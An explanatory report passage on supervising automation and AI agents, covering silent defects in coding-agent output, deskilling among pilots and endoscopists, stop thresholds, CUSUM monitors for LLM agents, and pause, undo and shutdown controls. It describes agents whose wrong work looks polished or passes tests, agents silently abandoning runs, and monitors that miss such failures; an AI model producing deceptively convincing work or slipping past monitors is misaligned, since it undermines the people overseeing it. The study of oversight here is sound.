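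A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came right after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust, but they treat the result as preliminary because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

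Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the running order. If their extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell far below that. Chance, or differences between those six people and the rest, probably explains some of the gap.

The overall success rate of 39% does not carry over directly to real work, because it depended heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and only 8% in another. The tasks were short, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Developers who know their own code and have to live with the consequences might do better.

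Developers might also do worse in real work, where silent defects may be rarer than in the study and so easier to miss. A third of the study's tasks had one. Participants also saw their results halfway through, and the overall success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant suspected a trap after seeing the results and checked more carefully. Few developers get such prompt feedback on the defects they missed.

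### Work that looks right

Most participants were actively checking the code, so wandering attention can't fully explain these results. Part of the difficulty is that an AI agent gives them fewer cues than a human colleague would.

A supervisor reviewing a junior colleague's work usually knows more than the work itself shows. They may have seen the colleague hesitate, ask a strange question or spend two days on a one-hour job. These signs are useful because the lack of understanding that causes them also causes mistakes.

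A language model learns from text that is often competently written, so its work can look polished even when it is wrong. It can also finish in seconds, so the time it takes may not help much in judging whether the work is right. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers struggled to tell correct AI-generated work from incorrect work, even when they felt confident in their judgement.

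Automation can also give people work they could not have done themselves. One participant in the coding study knew what output to expect but did not understand all of the code, and accepted it because the tests passed. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) compares generative AI to an elevator that takes people straight to floors they once had to climb to. A person who writes advanced code has usually spent years making and correcting mistakes, so a reviewer can assume some of that experience. That assumption is unsafe when the code comes from an agent whose competence varies from task to task and the user could not have written it.

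Agents leave some traces of difficulty in their logs, such as failed tests and repeated attempts, but the finished work may show no sign of them. Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back to see what it had built. Both would have missed any sign of trouble along the way.

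The missing-cue explanation is plausible, but *Looks Fine to Me* does not test it directly, because no group reviewed the same defects in code written by people. Silent defects in a colleague's code can also be very hard to find, and some participants might have missed them just as often. A better test would give reviewers identical code, tell some of them that a person wrote it, and vary how much of the author's working process they can see.

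### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

One person interviewed for the coding study said their programming skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Aviation researchers have studied this kind of skill loss for decades. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and others trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at the mental parts of the job, such as remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

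Today's airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the thinking that the 1971 pilots forgot how to do. Casner and colleagues asked whether this has the same effect as not flying. The 16 pilots they tested in a simulator averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the computer's steering commands, yet most of the 16 still flew well that way. As they approached the airport area, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They strayed from the assigned speed seven times in 48, compared with four in 48 when the autopilot was flying.

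The pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases while using automatic thrust and the computer's steering commands, but in only two of 32 when flying from the basic instruments.

The researchers then took away the flight computer and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their training but no longer practised. All but one could still tune in a beacon, and all but one could still fly to it. Their problems came later, when they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and what came next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach,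 and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no such errors.

Finally, Casner and colleagues made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns pilots of such failures.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged behind the true altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
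| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

The pilots were excellent at noticing that something was wrong but had more trouble with what came next. About a third did not look at the other altimeters or heading indicators, although these still worked. All five pilots who failed to compare altimeters deviated from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

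Pilots who said that their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues think this may be because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their thoughts drift, instead of mentally following what the computer is doing, lose their skills over the years. But the correlations come from 16 pilots on a single day. Pilots who were never good at navigation might also find the computer harder to follow, so their minds wander more.

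The experiment shows that these pilots' mental skills were weaker than their hand-flying, and automation is a likely reason. It does not measure how much skill they had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group that had flown without automation. The copilot had also been told not to point out problems, though a real copilot would.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

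Colonoscopy allows a more direct comparison. A doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with a higher rate tend to prevent more cancers. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

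In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared about three months before the system was introduced with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to it.

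| | Before the AI arrived | After, with the AI off | After, with the AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

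After AI was introduced, detection was about 3 points higher on days with it than on days without it, but both rates were below what the same doctors had achieved before it arrived. Comparing only those days would miss this drop. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials could exaggerate the benefits of AI in the same way, if the doctors in them have become worse at working without it.

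It is hard to be sure that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in a similar length of time before. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. The centres with the highest detection rates had the biggest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

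Loss of skill through lack of practice does not explain the decline very well, because these doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the problem was more habit and attention than ability, and it might be quicker to reverse.

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have reallocated their skills. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths can put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. The letter's writers consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. This is reasonable, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors improved at anything else. In their reply, the original researchers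 described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill after using AI.

### Specialists who felt their judgement fading

Other evidence comes from what experts report about themselves. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed five North American hospital sites through their first year with an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists and 12 medical physicists.

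With the system, planning became 15% faster, dose calculations improved and staff felt more confident. After a few months, however, some began to say their intuition was "rusting". One specialist admitted approving plans too quickly, and others accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them. Staff feared losing their hands-on skills and becoming bystanders in their own practice.

Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust" and argue that ordinary performance figures do not reveal it. Their account is more credible than a one-off survey because they spent a year in close contact with specialists. But it relies on interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions. They report a decline in judgement without having tested, before and after, how well anyone could plan a treatment unaided. The programmers who missed silent defects were confident in work that was wrong, so it would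 be unwise to treat people's impressions of their own skill, good or bad, as measurements.

### Where skill held up or improved

A longer study of colonoscopy found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched patients examined with and without AI, then analysed 4,712 examinations, half from each group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving even in the rooms without AI. The others showed no significant change there.

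*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it reassuring but notes that it covered a single centre and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Three years is a much better test of lasting skill loss than three months. But doctors at both the Polish and Japanese centres still did many examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who use it every time.

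*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more of the larger adenomas in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was also more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. This would be a problem of attention during the examination, and the adenoma detection rate would not show it, because a tiny growth counts as much as a large one. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so more people with advanced disease may have been in the rooms without AI despite the matching.

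AI may help some beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) compared 6,000 later, independent examinations by doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 5.3 percentage points more patients. They also took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera, so perhaps they had learned to look more carefully. However, there were only six doctors, so one or two unusually good ones could account for the difference.

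### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing some skills matters little. Few people regret being slower at long division now that they have calculators, and Rousse and Scapini note that architects adapted when drafting moved from paper to computers. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an article on AI in medicine, predicts that AI will help with tasks such as documentation, billing and scheduling. A doctor who gets worse at billing because a machine does it reliably is probably better off.

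A supervisor needs to keep a skill if they might have to take over the task, or if they need the skill to check the machine's work. Pilots may never have to navigate by radio beacon themselves if aircraft have enough reliable backups. But they need to be able to compare instruments that disagree, both to take over and to check the automation, because they use this skill precisely when the automation is wrong. Dropping a skill is also safer when the tool makes up for the loss, but it may not always do so. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, but ReachMD reports a German trial with 914 patients in which AI made no significant difference for experienced doctors.

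*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that supervising coding agents still depends on coding skill. Python proficiency, rather than experience with agents, predicted who found the silent defects. The sample was small, and the tasks were short enough for a good programmer to read every line, so the advantage of proficiency might be smaller in a large project. But programmers who stop writing code because an agent does it for them could be losing the skill they need to check the agent's work.

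The risk may be greater for people who never learn the skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose an ability. Rousse and Scapini worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people used to acquire the judgement they now need to direct AI. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the next generation of plant operators.

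The colonoscopy trainees are an encouraging exception, but they still had to steer the camera and judge each growth the AI marked. A junior developer who asks an agent for a finished program can skip nearly all the equivalent practice.

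## When stopping is the right decision

Knight's technicians could have disconnected the router before they found the fault. Whether a supervisor should stop a system before finding the fault depends on the harm a needless stop would do and the loss a timely one would prevent.

### The stop threshold

Suppose a supervisor suspects a fault and must either stop the system or let it run. Let p be the probability of a fault. If there is no fault, stopping causes a loss C, mainly from lost work and restarting. If there is a fault, letting the system run causes a further loss L that stopping would have avoided.

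Stopping is a mistake only if there is no fault, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C. Carrying on is a mistake only if there is one, so on average it costs p × L. Stopping is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the stop threshold. If a needless stop costs $2,000 and the avoidable loss is $200,000, the threshold is 2,000/202,000, or about 1%. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a fault after a single warning sign was 2%, which is above the threshold and so enough to justify stopping.

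A supervisor who stopped in 100 such situations would stop unnecessarily about 98 times, at a cost of $196,000, but would avoid two losses totaling $400,000. Although almost every stop would look like a mistake afterwards, stopping every time would save a net $204,000.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula as the one above, where C is the harm of treating someone who is healthy and L is the benefit of treating someone who is ill.

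| Cost of a needless stop | Avoidable loss | Stop threshold | Stop at a 2% suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% | Yes |
| $20,000 | $200,000 | 9% | No |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% | No |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 50% | No |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | 91% | No |

L includes only what a stop can still prevent. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a stop ten minutes before the failure ended would have avoided roughly $100 million, however much the firm had already lost. A stop avoids less if it misses part of the system, such as a queue of deletions.

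### Stop now or look first

Often the supervisor can also investigate before deciding. This avoids needless stops, but if there is a fault, the loss grows in the meantime.

Suppose the $200,000 loss builds up at $10,000 a minute for 20 minutes. A five-minute check costs $100 of the supervisor's time and shows for certain whether there is a fault. If there is one, the delay costs $50,000. The average cost of each choice depends on how likely a fault was before the check.

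| Probability of a fault | Carry on | Check first | Stop now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $100 | $125 | $1,999 | Carry on |
| 2% | $4,000 | $1,100 | $1,960 | Check first |
| 20% | $40,000 | $10,100 | $1,600 | Stop now |

So a 2% suspicion justifies stopping if the only alternative is to carry on, but a short check is better. At 2%, the check is worth its delay as long as it takes less than about nine minutes. If the whole $200,000 would be lost within the first two minutes, the check would come too late and the supervisor should stop at once.

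*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the same three zones for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without further tests when it is above an upper threshold, and test in between. In the example here, the two thresholds are about 0.07% and 3.7%.

Real checks also miss some faults. With a suspected 2% chance of a fault, checking first would cost $1,700 on average if the five-minute check found only 80% of faults, which is still cheaper than stopping. If it found only 60%, the average cost would be $2,300, and stopping would be cheaper. A check that could not reveal the fault, like many of those in the silent-defect experiment, only adds delay.

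### Detecting a change quickly

A supervisor watching a stream of results also has to decide when a run of slightly bad ones justifies stopping. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. The best-known method is CUSUM (cumulative sum).

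Suppose a system normally makes about 10 minor errors an hour, and the supervisor wants to know if the rate rises to 14. A simple version of CUSUM works as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Each hour, take the number of errors, subtract 12, and add the result to the total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, here 8.

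The number 12 is halfway between the normal rate and the rate to be detected. In the university course slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) gives this halfway point as the best choice for a shift of a given size.

| Hour | Errors | Errors minus 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 10 (alarm) |

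No single hour here is very unusual, so a rule that judged each hour separately might not raise an alarm. If the total didn't go back to zero, the good results in the first two hours would offset later bad ones, and the total after six hours would be only 5. A long clean record would then delay the alarm when something went wrong.

In the general version of CUSUM, each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, just as evidence adds up in the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule. If the observations are independent and their probability distributions before and after the change are known, a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting the change of any method with the same rate of false alarms.

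Lowering the threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average shifts after 500 observations, by too little to see in a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner but would also cause a false alarm at observation 112. But by their approximation for rare false alarms, reducing the rate from one in 1,000 observations to one in 10,000 lengthens the delay by only about a third.

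Researchers have begun to use CUSUM on AI systems. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a version of it flagged invented passages in a language model's answer after 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), while a simpler method with the same false-alarm rate took 31. Those figures cover only the passages it caught.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM alarms on agents, mostly those built on small models. Depending on the dataset, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of the runs in which an agent was stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which it had received the wrong document. It also missed runs that the agent had silently abandoned. When the monitor was calibrated on one model and used on another, it did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model fixed most of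 the problem.

Recalculating each total from the data the agent had received worked better than the statistical monitor on some of the same runs. This check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. Where a correct answer is easy to recompute, it makes sense to do that first.

A supervisor can add information that the running total leaves out. Someone has to choose what to measure and notice problems that don't affect that measurement, such as a missing test run. A supervisor may also know that errors have doubled only because the workload has, or that this morning's release makes a fault more likely. But Klein and colleagues believe people explain away a series of small anomalies, which can't happen with CUSUM.

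### From slowing down to shutting down

Stopping completely is only one possible response to an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists others, including human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a single feature.

| Response | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Slow down | A loss that grows more slowly when the system does, and work that can wait |
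| Require approval | A checkpoint before the harmful step, enough information to judge it, and few enough requests to read properly |
| Pause | A way to hold everything, including queued work, and to resume without losing track |
| Take over by hand | Working controls, a current picture of the situation, and a person with the skill and time to act |
| Undo | A saved state from before the fault, and effects that are reversible |
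| Shut down | A safe state, a command that reaches every part, and a plan for whoever depends on the system |

Milder responses can give the supervisor time to check. In the example above, running the system at a tenth of its speed would cut the average loss during a five-minute check from $1,000 to $100. If the supervisor could pause everything during the check at a cost of $500, the average cost at a 2% suspicion would fall from $1,100 to about $590.

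Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an approval checkpoint is too late if it comes after a payment is made or a message is sent. They also warn that constant requests for approval tire people and make approval habitual, and recommend saving requests for steps that are consequential, uncertain or hard to reverse.

Undoing an agent's work is harder than restoring a file. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment, because an agent that remembers work that no longer exists may carry on from the wrong place. It also keeps a record of earlier attempts so that the agent can use what it learned. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Restoring a snapshot also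 cannot recall an e-mail the agent has already sent.

Undoing steps can work well within those limits. Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for a control that used plain retries.

Outsiders can't easily tell which agents offer these controls. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described how the agent's use of tools was controlled. Only six clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and two described recovery. Developers may have controls that they don't publish, so these figures cover only what is documented.

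### When stopping is itself dangerous

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. Some systems can't reach one quickly. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and the drug pump in the heart operation kept delivering the drug after someone pressed "off".

Stopping can also leave work half done. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database, an abrupt halt may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither. Stopping between batches is safer, as is having a way to complete or reverse the current one. Handing control to a person is also risky, because someone who hasn't been following the work may need minutes to catch up when only seconds are available.

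Stopping can cause problems when other people need the space where a system stops, as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, found in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the blackout also caused a spike in requests. This created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer, adding to the congestion.

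Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waiting for a person is a sensible precaution when one car needs help on a quiet street, but during the blackout many cars needed help at once, for the same reason, and were waiting in the middle of junctions. Waymo said it had established its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet.

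Waymo then suspended the service until the next day. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that the company told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves. This staged shutdown included a safer place to stop and an order for clearing the streets. The order can matter because some robotaxis were blocking others. A system that treats each car independently may have difficulty freeing them, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.

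Waymo planned to give its cars more information about power cuts, but a different emergency could still strand them. In November 2026, it paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

When stopping is itself dangerous, a fault must be much more likely before stopping is worthwhile. Suppose that halting the system in the earlier example does $150,000 of damage whether or not there is a fault. A needless stop now costs $152,000, and a justified one saves only $50,000, so the threshold rises from a 1% chance of a fault to about 75%. If engineers can build an orderly way to stop that avoids the damage, the supervisor can again reasonably act on a faint suspicion.

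### Why late intervention is harder

Waiting usually makes it clearer whether there is a fault. But stopping later prevents less of the damage, and a clean stop may become harder. The people involved also get busier.

In *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, Woods and Patterson (2000) describe a problem they call escalation. A fault in one part of a process disturbs other parts, and each disturbance produces new data and alarms. Operators have more to monitor and more explanations to consider just when they need to protect the system, revise their plans and brief colleagues. Some of their decisions also can't be reversed after a certain time.

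Several minutes into a space shuttle's ascent, a controller noticed that the hydraulic fluid in one of its auxiliary power units was dropping, and the team recognised a leak. A quick calculation showed that the leak rate was below the limit NASA had set in advance for aborting the mission, so the shuttle continued into orbit.

The controllers then had to inform the flight director and the other teams and decide how to protect the system before the ascent ended. They changed the order in which the power units would shut down to learn more about the leak. More and more people became involved as the engineers who had designed the units asked questions and meetings were held about how the leak might affect a planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth. Deciding whether to abort had been comparatively simple because the symptom was clear and the limit already existed.

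Badly designed tools make escalation worse by requiring attention when people have least to spare. Woods and Patterson describe diagnostic programs that gave explanations only after reaching a conclusion. By then, operators were dealing with the consequences of the fault, and they ignored the explanations. A coding agent that responds to an emergency with several pages about what it has done could cause the same problem.

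This favours intervening early, but not always by stopping the system completely. Woods and Patterson note that reacting too quickly can create new problems, as it did when Knight's technicians removed the new code. While the situation is still calm, a supervisor can often slow the system down or call in a colleague with little disruption.

### Where the formula breaks down

Supervisors rarely know p, the chance of a fault, but they only need to know whether it is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, someone who puts p anywhere between 2% and 10% should stop, provided that no useful check is available. If the threshold is 5%, that range is too wide to decide whether to stop, and a better estimate is worth some effort.

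The costs are a matter of judgement too. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the original medical model has seen little use, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those doctors apply. The gap may arise partly because people don't weigh every kind of harm equally. A supervisor who expects blame for a needless halt might treat its $2,000 cost as $6,000. That raises the threshold to 2.9%, so the supervisor would no longer stop at a 2% suspicion.

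The formula can also count the harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. A supervisor would make a similar mistake by defining a "fault" as something that causes a serious loss and then letting the seriousness affect both p and L.

If a stop costs $2,000 and the possible loss is $2 billion, the threshold for stopping is a one-in-a-million chance of that loss. If the loss has no limit, any suspicion is enough. A supervisor who followed this rule would hardly ever let the system run. Designers would do better to cap the loss, for example with a spending limit or restricted permissions, than to rely on someone to react to every oddity.

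Losses may also fall on people who have no say in the decision. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. If customers would bear $180,000 of a $200,000 loss, a firm that counts only its own $20,000 will set its threshold for stopping at 9% instead of 1%. It will carry on at a 2% suspicion, although stopping would be better for the firm and its customers combined.

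Finally, each false stop may make people slower to respond to the next warning. The formula can include this cost. If a needless stop costs $2,000 today and another $5,000 in weaker responses later, the threshold rises to 3.4%, but hardly anyone could estimate that second cost reliably. A cheap check or a brief pause is often a better answer to weak suspicions, because it does less to weaken later responses.

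### Fixed rules and judgement

The main advantage of a fixed rule, as the shuttle's abort limit shows, is that people can work it out calmly beforehand. During the emergency, the controllers only had to compare the leak rate with the limit. A rule also lets someone stop without diagnosing the problem, and it protects them from blame if the stop was unnecessary.

Judgements about when to stop automation may be less consistent than people expect. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three people the same written instructions and asked them to mark where they would interrupt a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was common to all three. Their agreement was barely better than chance. This was a single run, and the agent eventually fixed the bug, so perhaps no moment clearly called for an interruption.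 People might agree much more about an agent that was about to delete a database.

Rules can fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Asking a person to confirm an uncertain crossing was a reasonable rule for a small fleet, but it worked badly when a blackout left many cars needing confirmation at once. Rules can also go out of date without anyone noticing, like the alarms that Dubey moved to a different model. And a fixed limit can't account for a stop that does little harm at midnight but is dangerous at midday.

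Automation should handle the response to fast failures, as Bainbridge advises. For slower ones, a rule can set the point at which the supervisor must stop the system, while leaving them free to stop it earlier on a suspicion they can't yet explain. If stopping is itself dangerous, the supervisor needs more discretion and a rehearsed way to bring the system to a safe state.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a rule that disconnected the router when the account passed its $2 million limit might have taken effect almost at once. But Knight would first have had to find out how often ordinary trading would trigger the rule.

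## How well people stop automation in practice

Airlines have a stopping rule of the kind Knight lacked, but pilots rarely follow it. If an aircraft is not properly set up for landing by a certain height, the crew is supposed to abandon the landing, climb away and try again, which is called going around. Crews do so in about 3% of the cases the rule covers. Developers who supervise coding agents also let most of the agents' actions go ahead, although people in some other jobs have been good at overruling faulty machines.

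### Landings that crews should have abandoned

An approach is "stable" when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its engines, wheels and flaps set for landing. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation recommends that aircraft be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines tell crews to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) if the aircraft fails to meet even one requirement for a stable approach below the set height.

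About 4% of approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Crews abandon about 12 of every 400 unstable approaches, or 3%, and land from the rest. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that a couple of airlines claimed nearly 100% compliance. If those claims are true, the low rate elsewhere is not inevitable.

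To find out why crews continue, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots with a median of 10,000 flying hours. Each described either their last go-around or their last landing from an unstable approach. Many had done both in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly chose which one these pilots described, so differences between the answers are less likely to reflect different kinds of pilot.

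| Average score among the randomly assigned pilots | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling for threats (out of 6) | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Influence of the aircraft's instability on the decision (out of 4) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Influence of the pilot's own experience (out of 4) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Influence of pressure from colleagues (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
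| Influence of company pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Felt they had made the right decision (out of 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Pilots who landed said their own experience influenced them most, and they had thought the situation was manageable. They rarely blamed pressure from their company. Neither tiredness nor doubts about their ability to fly a go-around made a detectable difference.

Fewer than half of the pilots who landed had discussed going around with their colleague. About 56% of pilots who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who landed. A spoken prompt may therefore influence the decision considerably, although a more alarming approach would make both a prompt and a go-around more likely.

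Conditions were somewhat worse on the approaches that pilots abandoned. Pilots reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, in 20% of them, compared with 13% of those that ended in a landing. They also had trouble seeing the runway or its lights more often (19% compared with 10%). So crews took some account of danger. But the pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier on average, and those who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it was.

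Many of the pilots who landed after an unstable approach regretted it, even though they mostly described the landing itself as normal. They also tended to think their company's criteria for going around were unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis suspect that this view is partly a rationalisation, which pilots then carry into their next unstable approach.

However, the pilots have a point about the criteria. In a separate part of the survey, they said an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. Going around also has risks, and crews report that about one go-around in 10 has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit. Blajev and Curtis accept that the Foundation's guidance may call for go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk.

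Some of the 388 landings therefore probably followed approaches that were not dangerous enough to justify stopping. But the 388 also include the most dangerous unstable approaches, and the rule existed so that crews would not have to tell the two apart in the last minute of a flight.

### Plan-continuation bias

Plan-continuation bias, which pilots call "press-on-itis", is the tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have changed. It differs from fixation, in which people fail to revise a mistaken assessment. A crew that presses on may know that the approach is unstable but expect to fix it in time.

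The plan is usually sound when people make it, then goes wrong gradually. An aircraft is slightly high, then slightly fast, and the crew knows how to correct both. At each moment, continuing for a few more seconds appears harmless, while a go-around would clearly use fuel, cause delay and add work. A crew can reach the runway this way without ever deciding to land from an unstable approach. The survey is consistent with this account, since most of the pilots who landed had not discussed going around.

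A supervisor can do the same with an AI agent. After an hour of work, the agent seems to need only one more fix, and then another. Stopping would mean admitting that the hour was wasted, but continuing cannot recover that time. It is more useful for the supervisor to ask whether they would let this agent finish the job if they were starting now, with the code in its present state.

Continuing can also be sensible when a task is nearly finished. Stopping a database migration that is 90% done, for example, may do more harm than finishing it. A landing is different because the dangerous part comes at the end.

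It is hard to say how much harm this bias does. Blajev and Curtis cite an earlier analysis of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents, which found press-on-itis in 42% of them. The analysts knew how each flight had ended, so hindsight may have influenced them. Crews began a go-around in 17% of those events, a higher rate than in ordinary unstable approaches. The comparison is rough because the 76 events were not all unstable approaches, but it shows that accident counts alone cannot establish how dangerous it is to press on.

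Most crews who continue when they should stop still land safely, so each safe landing can make continuing feel more normal, as safe launches did at NASA.

### How developers supervise coding agents

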